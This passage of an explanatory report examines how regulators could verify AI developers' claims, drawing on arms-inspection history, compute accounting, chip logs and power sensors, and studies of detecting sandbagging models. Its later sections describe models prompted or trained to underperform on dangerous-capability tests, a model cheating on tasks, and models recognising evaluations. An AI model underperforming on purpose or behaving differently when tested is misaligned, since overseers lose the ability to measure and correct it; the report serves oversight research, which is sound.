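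Accounting had shown that North Korea's declaration was false, but not how much plutonium the country had separated. Albright thought it might be 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two bombs, but warned that such estimates could be too high because no analyst wanted to guess too low.

North Korea made the inspectors' work easier by being specific. It declared an amount, a date and a source for the plutonium, and inspectors could check each against the samples. If it had declared only "small-scale experiments", they could have contradicted much less with the same samples.

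### Iraq, before and after it disarmed

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid the extent of its nuclear programme from the United States. Inspectors uncovered much of it after Iraq's defeat, but Iraq continued to conceal some nuclear work and most of its biological weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman attribute the discovery of the rest to the lucky defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law in 1995, after a family dispute.

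UN inspectors had already exposed part of the program. They found that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could have used, and a month before the defection, Iraq admitted producing biological agents. The defection then led Iraq to hand over many more documents and admit that it had loaded the agents into weapons.

By 1996, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It had no such weapons in 2003, when the United States invaded largely because it believed Iraq had them. American intelligence agencies had based their conclusion almost entirely on presumption. They weren't surprised to find no direct evidence, because Iraq had hidden weapons so well in the past.

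This reasoning makes it nearly impossible for an innocent state to clear itself. Suppose officials are 90 per cent sure that a state has weapons and think a search would miss them four times out of five. If the search finds nothing, they should still be 88 per cent sure.

Iraq could have provided stronger evidence by opening every site, but Coe and Vaynman argue that this would have endangered Saddam. He lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at these sensitive places, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

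Many writers say instead that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject this, citing Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for it in Iraqi records. They also conclude that there would have been no war without the conflict between inspection and security. This is less convincing because it assumes that Washington would have accepted proof of disarmament and left Saddam in power.

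A developer that refuses an audit might have an innocent reason, such as protecting its training methods, but a regulator it has misled before will find that hard to believe.

### How long the secrets lasted

| Case | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese army in Korea | weeks | its own attack |
| North Korea's plutonium | 2 months after the declaration | chemical samples, though not the amount |
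| Iraq's biological weapons after the Gulf War | 4 years | import records, then a defector |
| The Gorizia's weight | almost 5 years | an accident that brought it to a British base |
| The Bismarck's weight | about 9 years | the German navy's own records |
| Soviet biological weapons after the ban | about 17 years | a defector |

The two cases with inspectors on the ground ended sooner than the three treaty violations without them. This is only weak evidence that inspections work faster, because Iraq had just lost a war and couldn't easily turn inspectors away. The list also leaves out every state that nobody caught.

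Inspectors did best when they combined methods. In North Korea, samples showed that something was wrong, and satellite photographs showed where the missing evidence might be. Either would have been less persuasive alone, since a buried building could have many purposes.

### From weapons to AI models

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most intrusive for weapons that are small, quick to produce and similar to civilian products. They give warships as an easy case and cyber weapons as a hard one. A frontier model is much closer to a cyber weapon, since it fits on a few disks and the same model can both write a company's product code and break into computers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for governments, which want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

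Software also leaves no isotopes, so swabbing a server won't show when a developer trained a model or how capable it was. A developer can rewrite a log far more easily than North Korea could clean its laboratory. The large data centres where developers train frontier models are as conspicuous as shipyards, but a satellite photograph reveals little about the models inside, just as the sight of the Bismarck under construction didn't reveal its extra 6,700 tons.

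Regulators can still copy the way inspectors tested North Korea's declaration. If a developer has to state when it trained each model and how much compute it used, regulators can check those claims against other records. They can check almost nothing in a statement that its models are "not yet dangerous".

Governments have more power over companies in their own territory than inspectors had over North Korea. They can require access by law, and a company can't respond by withdrawing from a treaty. A company mainly fears that an inspector will leak its methods to competitors, which is serious but not life-threatening. An agreement between governments to limit AI would face the full problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. American inspectors in Chinese data centres, or Chinese inspectors in American ones, would learn which equipment to sabotage as well as whether the other side was keeping its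 promise.

Inspectors might reduce this risk with an arrangement like the sensor at the missile factory. They could run a fixed set of tests on a developer's own computers and take away only the scores, without seeing the model's internals or how the developer trained it. They would still need to know that the tested model was the developer's best. This is harder to check than missile production, because every missile had to leave the factory through a gate that inspectors could watch, while a developer can use its best model for years without moving it out of the building.

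## Accounting for computing power

A developer can't train a frontier model without running tens of thousands of chips for weeks. Those chips are expensive, draw as much electricity as a city, and often belong to another company. An inspector can therefore compare the computing power a developer has with the uses it declares, and look for anything large that is missing. This is compute accounting, and it starts from a simple formula:

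training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the share of that maximum that goes into useful work, which is well below 100 per cent because chips often wait for data. Take 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100. At 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they perform

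10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about three times the threshold in the Californian and New York laws. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

### Balancing the books

Now take a developer with 500,000 of these chips. Over a year it has 4.38 billion chip-hours to spend. It declares training runs, experiments and customer service that together explain 90 per cent of them, which leaves 438 million. At 40 per cent utilisation, those hours could hold a training run of

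438,000,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

So a training run bigger than Grok 4's could be missing from a ledger that is 90 per cent complete. To rule out a hidden run of a given size, the inspector has to get the unexplained share below the figure for that size in this table.

| Hidden run | Share of a year's chip-hours, 500,000 chips | Share of a year's chip-hours, 1.74 million chips |
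|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.6% | 0.46% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.9% | 2.3% |

The last column uses the median estimate of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The biggest developers, which are also the most likely to have something worth hiding, need the most exact accounting of their computing power.

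Even an honest developer would struggle to explain 98.4 per cent of its chip-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that research involves failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. They also show that research uses a very large share of computing power. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only 9.6 per cent of it went into the final training runs of models it released. The figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The three companies spent the rest on experiments, artificial training data and models they never released.

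At $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, or 3 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research computing outside its final runs. A developer could therefore account for all its computing power truthfully while including a major internal model in the total for "experiments". To learn about such models, a regulator has to ask developers to list every run above a certain size separately.

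Developers declare training runs in operations, because the laws use that unit, but inspectors can most easily count chip-hours. The conversion depends on utilisation, which varies from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes three ways to compare declared operations with chip-hours.

- The inspector can assume that declared work ran about as efficiently as possible. The run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP took 216 million chip-hours. If the inspector thinks a good team would have reached 50 per cent utilisation, it credits the developer with only 173 million, and the other 43 million remain unexplained.
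- The inspector can measure the chips' electricity use and estimate how many operations they performed. But the number of operations per unit of energy depends on the type of work, the temperature and the chip's clock speed. Chips also repeat some calculations to save memory. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips actually performed 1.5 × 10²⁵.
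- The inspector can check whether the pattern of power use or data traffic over time fits the work the developer declared.

The cautious versions of these methods will sometimes flag honest developers. Suppose an inspector audits 100 developers, five of which are hiding a large run. If all five have a gap in their accounts, and so do a fifth of the honest developers, the inspector will find 24 gaps, 19 of them at honest developers. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest developers run their chips more efficiently so that fewer of them have gaps.

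### What public evidence can fill in

No regulator is known to keep a ledger like this, but outsiders can estimate some of what it would record. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI's researchers work from data on sales, spending, electrical power and buildings (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026).

Chip sales set an upper limit on how much computing power exists, but they don't show who is using it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation. The difference of about 4 million comes from an assumed delay of one quarter between sale and use. It is as large as the combined computing capacity of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was probably less than 4 million.

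Cloud records are much better evidence. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. These companies usually bill by the chip-hour, which is the unit the ledger uses, and they have no obvious reason to falsify an invoice to help a customer. A regulator with the legal power to collect invoices could check most of the two developers' capacity without relying on the developers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about 1.4 per cent of that. Google DeepMind mostly uses its parent company's chips, so a regulator could not check most of its capacity through outside invoices. Epoch AI can say only that it had the equivalent of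 between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s.

A developer's electricity use and its spending give two estimates of its computing power, which can be checked against each other. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) derives a figure of 1.74 million H100s from OpenAI's disclosure that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. An estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending is close, at 1.64 million, but for the end of 2024 the spending estimate is about 30 per cent higher than the one from electricity use. Anthropic's figures fit less well, since it had about 75 per cent of OpenAI's capacity by electricity use but spent only 42 per cent as much. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year might explain this. Anthropic's electricity figure might also be wrong, because it comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors.

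Data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates that one campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, holds the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s. Satellite images can help inspectors find such sites and judge their size, but Baker and colleagues treat the images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for OpenAI's computing power runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100s. The difference, 0.94 million chips, could perform 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year at 40 per cent utilisation, enough for more than 100 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. The public evidence is therefore precise enough to rank some developers by size, but far too imprecise to reveal an undisclosed training run.

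### Chips that keep their own logs

Shavit (2023) proposed having the chips record what they do, to catch large training runs that break agreed rules. The paper's title, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, refers to a Google DeepMind language model.

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, that is in the chip's memory. The chip stores a hash of this copy, which is a short code that practically no other data would produce.
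2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and read the hashes. The developer has to produce a transcript that accounts for each one.
4. The inspectors and the developer jointly rerun small parts of the transcript to check that it is genuine.
5. Chip-producing countries track chips from the factory onwards, so that a developer can't own chips the inspectors have never heard of.

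The sample can be surprisingly small. Suppose a hidden run used a share φ of the developer's chips for a month, and each chip saves a copy every ten days on average. The chance that a chip in the run saved at least one is 1 − e⁻³, or 95 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one of these chips, inspectors need to sample

ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.95φ)

That is 24 chips if the run used a tenth of them, and 242 if it used a hundredth. The total number of chips hardly matters, so 24 inspections would be enough for the developer with 500,000 chips. Shavit estimated that finding any run of about 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

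The scheme is designed to protect secrets by giving inspectors hashes and never letting them take the data or weights away. Besides counting operations, inspectors who know which run produced the weights can in principle check what data went into it and how the finished model performs on agreed tests.

But Shavit's design still has open problems. Companies use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, and there was no straightforward way to distinguish this work from AI training, so some chips would need an exemption. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Rerunning part of a training run also gives slightly different weights each time, because of random effects in the hardware, so inspectors have to decide how large a difference to accept.

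The scheme depends on spotting a false transcript without repeating the whole run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, found a cheap way to do much of this. A language model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on than similar text it hasn't seen, and the effect fades as training continues. If a developer says that a model read certain documents at a certain stage, the version saved just after that stage should do unusually well on them. The measure is

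memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on the claimed text

If the errors are 3.0 and 2.8, memorisation is the difference, 0.2. If the developer made up that stage of the transcript, memorisation should be close to zero. Inspectors can test a small sample of documents at every stage and rerun only the stages that look wrong, since reruns use a lot of computing power.

The checks added as little as 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for training, and they caught every method of forging such transcripts known from earlier research. But Choi and colleagues tested them on small models and don't claim that they are provably secure. The checks will probably miss a few omitted documents. They also protect secrets less well than Shavit's full scheme is meant to, because the inspector has to see the training data and the weights. A genuine transcript proves only that the declared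 run took place, so inspectors still need to count chips to find out whether there was another run.

### Sensors and network taps

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each is meant to provide separate evidence, so that verification would still work if one or two layers failed. To protect secrets, much of the analysis would run on secured computers that neither side could tamper with alone.

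After a literature review and 18 interviews with experts, Baker and colleagues concluded that the layers based on people could start with little preparation, but that determined developers could probably defeat the technical layers until research had progressed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a more optimistic assessment of compute accounting, rating its feasibility as medium and the time needed as less than a year.

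In large training runs, chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls regularly. Answering customers' questions produces a less regular pattern. In the autumn of 2026, researchers published three tests of the sensor layer. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measured real chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter for an entire data centre.

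| Test | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings from one chip | 97% accuracy in telling training, use of a model and non-AI work apart |
| Kimpson and colleagues | simulated power use of a data centre | detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with 1% false alarms |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recorded chip current | flagged at least 99.9% of time windows with prohibited training; one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work |

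False alarms are a bigger problem than they look. Kimpson and colleagues' 1 per cent rate applies to each of the 288 five-minute windows in a day, so an innocent data centre would set off about three alarms a day. They deal with this by combining all of a day's windows into one much stricter test. At a rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 270,000 a day. However, a single alarm is too little evidence to establish that rate, and a real system could wait for alarms from many chips before acting.

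Power meters reveal little about a developer's methods, and inspectors could add some of them to existing data centres. But they detect training by a rhythm in power use that some innocent work shares, and they can't identify which model is being trained. Kimpson's monitor also has to learn from a recording of permitted work, and if that recording is corrupt, the monitor may miss training without any sign that it has. Nobody has yet published a test on a real data centre full of chips.

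*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a network tap that captures all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. This would make it harder to get the results of undeclared work out, but it wouldn't directly prevent the work or show that it had happened. Additional taps, placed between the chips, could capture the calculations themselves, but they would put the developer's secrets at greater risk.

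### Reports just below a threshold

A regulator without sensors can still look for patterns in what developers report. If some developers understate their computing power to avoid a threshold, more models should appear just below it than just above.

If developers ignore the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, a model whose reported training compute is between 0.8 and 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about equally likely to fall on either side of it. With ten models in that range, the chance that nine or more fall below the threshold is 11 in 1,024, or about 1 per cent, so the regulator would have good reason to be suspicious if that happened. With only four models, all of them would fall below it by luck one time in 16, so no result could be very persuasive.

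Frontier AI is usually closer to the second case. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that in the median year since 2010, only three notable models were trained with more than a tenth of the computing power of the largest run. That tenfold range is far wider than the band in the example.

The check would be weak even with ten models. Suppose that half of the developers that would have landed just above the threshold report a figure just below it. On average, three-quarters of the models would then fall below, but a regulator that waits for nine or more out of ten would detect the manipulation only 24 per cent of the time. With 40 models, a similarly strict check would look for 28 or more below the threshold and would detect the manipulation about 82 per cent of the time. Epoch AI projects more than 200 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, so there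 may eventually be enough models for the check, although the most capable ones will probably be far above the threshold by then.

A cluster wouldn't prove that anyone had lied, either. A developer can lawfully stop training at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to avoid the duties that come with a larger model, and then report that figure accurately.

### How loosely compute limits capability

Even a regulator that knew exactly how much computing power went into every model would have only a rough idea of what the models could do, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations.

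Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that puts the rate lower, at twofold to sixfold, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests it might be sixtyfold. The estimates differ so widely partly because developers often keep their training compute secret, and partly because benchmarks saturate too quickly to show long-term trends.

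The table shows what the range would mean for a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed in two years | Share of a year's chip-hours, 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.4% |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.016% |
| 50 times | 4 × 10²² FLOP | 0.0006% |

In the middle row, 1,000 chips could do the job in 29 days. No realistic ledger could rule that out for a company with half a million chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly argues that regulatory compute thresholds would have to keep falling and that small, unmonitored clusters would eventually matter too.

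This may be too pessimistic. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured progress comes from a few inventions that help large training runs more than small ones. Epoch AI describes one of its comparisons, in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. On these findings, a small hidden run would gain less than the averages suggest. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying the results to frontier models requires a very long extrapolation.

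Training compute for the largest models has also grown about fivefold a year, so a developer hiding the best model in the world probably still needs a huge training run. Compute accounting will become unreliable for detecting models at a fixed level of danger well before it does for models at the frontier.

Better data can also make computing power a poor guide to ability. A developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of the stronger model's abilities with about 3 per cent of the computing power. Anthropic staff used Model 2 to produce training data, and the computing power that went into Model 2 wouldn't be counted in the final training run of any model that learned from it.

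Ranking models by training compute can put them in the wrong order of capability. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its weaker predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Meanwhile, OpenAI's total spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A regulator that looked only at the final training runs would have concluded that OpenAI's models were becoming less capable.

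Part of the reason is reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the pace of improvement nearly doubled from 2024, around the time developers began using this method heavily to train models that reason before answering. Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts at a task. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 per cent utilisation for this stage, compared with 15 to 35 per cent for earlier stages of training. At 10 per cent, running the 100,000 chips from the first example for the same 90 days would cost the developer the same amount but perform only 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the American thresholds.

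Developers can also make a finished model perform better by letting it work for longer. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that using 100 times as much computing power to run a model improves its results as much as doing 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* objects that the data behind this estimate are thin and that the cost of reaching any given ability falls quickly. The effect itself is well established. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the usual limits in tests changes how capable models appear and how fast the frontier seems to advance.

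A developer can get far more out of a model in-house than customers do by using more computing power on each task. The model's training compute doesn't include this extra computing power. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that training thresholds are useful for deciding which models to look at first, but aren't enough on their own to regulate AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, which can alter a model's abilities considerably, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing power of the original training.

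A developer's internal use of its models also appears in its computing accounts, and may be the most informative entry there. If that use rose from 5 to 30 per cent of the developer's chip-hours in a few months, the developer would probably have a model that its staff found very useful. But it could also have hired more people or started a large project with an old model, so the regulator would have to ask what caused the increase.

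### What a gap can prove

Compute accounting can prove at most that a developer has capacity it hasn't explained. The missing 438 million chip-hours might have gone into a secret model, idle machines, abandoned experiments or inefficient code, and the developer may not have kept good enough records to say which. As with North Korea's plutonium, inspectors can find that a declaration is wrong without learning what is missing. But they can use the accounts to identify which months, data centres and runs to ask about.

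Computing records that add up are weaker evidence of what a developer's models can do than of how it used its computing power. A developer can list every training run with its exact size and still mislead a regulator about how well the resulting models perform.

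## Testing a model for hidden ability

Computing records can show that a developer trained a large model, but finding out what the model can do requires testing it. An ordinary test sets only a lower limit on the model's ability, because the model may fail at a task it could do with better elicitation.

Repeating the same test doesn't rule out hidden ability. Suppose a model fails a hacking task 60 times. A model that succeeded 5 per cent of the time would fail all 60 attempts less than one time in 20, so the tester can be fairly sure the true rate is below 5 per cent. But this holds only for the prompt, tools and time limit in that test, and the model might succeed half the time with better tools.

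### How testers raise the score

Giving a model more attempts is the simplest kind of elicitation. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 92 per cent chance in 50. The extra attempts are only useful to someone who can tell which one worked. A hacker can usually tell, but a scientist choosing between 50 plans for a two-year experiment can't.

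Anthropic used several other methods on Mythos 5.1, which it released in September 2026. In one hacking test, software prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early. In a test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic raised the time limit from two hours to 24, doubled the amount of text the model could process, and provided eight graded attempts by an earlier model. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure.

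For some biology tests, Anthropic used a version of the model without its usual safeguards, because a refusal can look like inability. But that version still occasionally refused or underperformed, and Anthropic suspected that some of the version's scientific weaknesses were worse than the finished model's. These problems modestly reduced Anthropic's confidence in the results.

In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly estimate an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested, and METR concluded that it would need additional hard tasks to find the limit.

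Anthropic uses its CoBench test to put a rough upper limit on a model's ability. The model has to diagnose problems that the company's engineers have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85 per cent, so a lower score is evidence that a model can't. This works only if testers have brought out the model's best performance. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for such work. Anthropic suggested that Mythos 5.1 might have run shorter investigations during the test, but didn't think this affected the score much.

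### Catching models that underperform on purpose

*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) showed that prompts can make GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus fail tests of dangerous abilities but not tests of harmless ones. Researchers have since studied whether testers can detect this.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran between two teams of three or four people. A red team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability, and a blue team had to work out which ones. To make this harder, the red team gave some of the models odd but harmless habits.

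The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, changing their prompts and examining their internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate that it was hiding ability, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | hid ability on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | hid ability on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
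| Baobab | honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

Before training the models, the blue team caught one of the two that were hiding ability and wrongly accused all three honest ones. It missed Cedar, the second model hiding ability, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". With training, it caught Cedar but missed the first, and wrongly accused two of the three honest models. The estimates are probably exaggerated, since the rules required at least 90 per cent for a model hiding ability and at most 50 per cent for an honest one.

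Tossing a coin for each model would give two or fewer right answers half the time, so bad luck could explain the final result. Taylor and colleagues warn that one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate how reliable the methods are. In the practice game, where the red team made little effort, the blue team identified one model with hidden ability and flagged none without it.

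The blue team and its AI assistants searched the models' answers for implausible mistakes. They found many in the honest models' answers but none in Cedar's. An AI assistant accused Baobab of hiding ability, partly because its accuracy on one test, 49.9 per cent, was so close to half. The team also suspected Yew because it performed poorly for its apparent size, but Yew was a padded copy of a small model that the team already knew to be honest.

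**Changing the prompt.** The team tried worked examples and 16 instructions, including Bible verses, on the theory that a model hiding its ability would improve more than an honest one. They correctly suspected Oak on hacking tasks after its score rose by 8 percentage points. But some honest models improved more than Cedar, and different models responded to different prompts.

**Probes.** A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The team trained probes to distinguish a model told to play an honest character from one told to play a dishonest character, then ran them during the tests. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to double negatives. The team didn't trust the readings enough to act on them, so it cleared Cedar.

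**Training on one example.** The team trained a model on a single correct solution and tested it again. One example should teach a model little, but may be enough to bring out an ability it already has. Cedar improved greatly, especially on the tests where it had hidden the most. The team ran out of time to try this on hacking tasks. Taylor and colleagues later did, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points, although it had been hiding only about 13. A model's improvement can therefore overstate how much it was hiding. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on science questions. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves.

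Other methods did worse. Training a model on one kind of test exposed Cedar's hidden ability on other kinds, but didn't expose Oak, which was hiding only one ability. Training models not to refuse requests didn't help. After the game, the researchers added random noise to the weights of the two models that had been hiding abilities, which can disrupt whatever is suppressing a model's performance. The best scores rose by about 9 per cent on average where the models were hiding ability, but also by about 4 per cent where they were performing well.

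Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on correct examples to remove any underperformance, without first trying to prove that a model is hiding ability. Drag-racing officials similarly gave a car a higher rating without accusing its maker of lying. Taylor and colleagues still want better detection methods, because developers and regulators need to know whether models are underperforming deliberately.

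The recommended training needs correct examples, which may not exist for open-ended work such as planning research. A model that underperforms for reasons of its own may also resist training better than Cedar and Oak did.

### Why most alarms would be false

Two of the five models in the game were hiding ability. The share among real models is probably much lower, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose testers examine 1,000 models and do far better than the blue team did, catching 90 per cent of those hiding ability and wrongly flagging 5 per cent of honest ones.

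| Share of models hiding ability | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 1% | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 0.1% | about 1 | about 50 | 2% |

In the middle row, ten models are hiding ability and 990 are honest, so even with a low false-alarm rate, most flags are wrong. Catching all ten would raise the share of correct flags only from 15 to 17 per cent. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5 to 0.5 per cent would raise it to 65 per cent.

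Testers could also give every flagged model a second, equally accurate test. If the two tests made unrelated mistakes, about eight guilty models and two or three honest ones would fail both, and 77 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. But tests often make the same mistakes, as they did with Baobab, which looked guilty in its written answers, in the probe readings and after training. A flag is therefore a good reason to test a model more thoroughly, but not enough to accuse its developer.

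### When the developer may be hiding something

Taylor and colleagues note that their game represents a malicious developer trying to fool its evaluators, since the red team built the underperformance directly into the models. The blue team had full copies of the models, but outside testers usually don't, so they have to trust that the right model is answering.

Even when a developer is honest, testers may unknowingly test the wrong model. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 to the public as Fable 5.1, which on most interfaces passes requests that look like hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. Someone who tested Fable 5.1's hacking ability would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8. Anthropic explains this in its system card, the document it publishes with each model, and reports results for Mythos 5.1 without the safeguards.

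A model can also change after testing. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release. Elsewhere, METR calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early". Developers routinely keep improving a model until release, so the test results then apply to an older version.

Testers can ask the developer about things the testers can't see. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist". The answers increased METR's confidence that its measurements weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). METR cut the checklist's exact wording and some of its details from the public report. Sato, who works at METR, said the cuts didn't affect METR's conclusions, but outsiders can't judge how probing the questions were without the missing text.

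METR relied on similar information when it evaluated a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged the model a low-risk improvement partly because there had been no "risk-critical changes" to its design or training incentives. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

A written assurance is still only the developer's word, but it makes the developer either tell the truth or state a specific falsehood that an employee might recognise. The wording matters because a developer could truthfully deny training a model to fail METR's tests if it had trained the model to fail someone else's and the model had then begun failing METR's too. The developer would find it harder to mislead METR if asked whether it knew of any reason why the results might be too low.

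METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, the text a model writes as it works through a task. The review found many cases of the model cheating on tasks, and helped METR conclude that it probably wasn't underperforming strategically. This method can catch a model that has to think about how to fail, but would probably miss one that a developer had trained to fail automatically, so testers also need the developer's assurances.

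Models also increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a choice, in 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. As cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed. The audit didn't measure ability, so it isn't evidence that the model hid any ability.

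### What METR knew about Mythos 5.1

For its September evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of the team that tracks AI's contribution to the company's research. METR also used what it had learned from earlier models, and had 10 business days to run a few tests of its own.

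Mythos 5.1 did particularly well at speeding up the training of a small language model, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained it for similar tasks. The model performed below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

METR also relied on a source it couldn't disclose, which made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Readers can't assess that source, and the upper limit matters most when a developer might be understating what its model can do. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic didn't pay for the evaluation.

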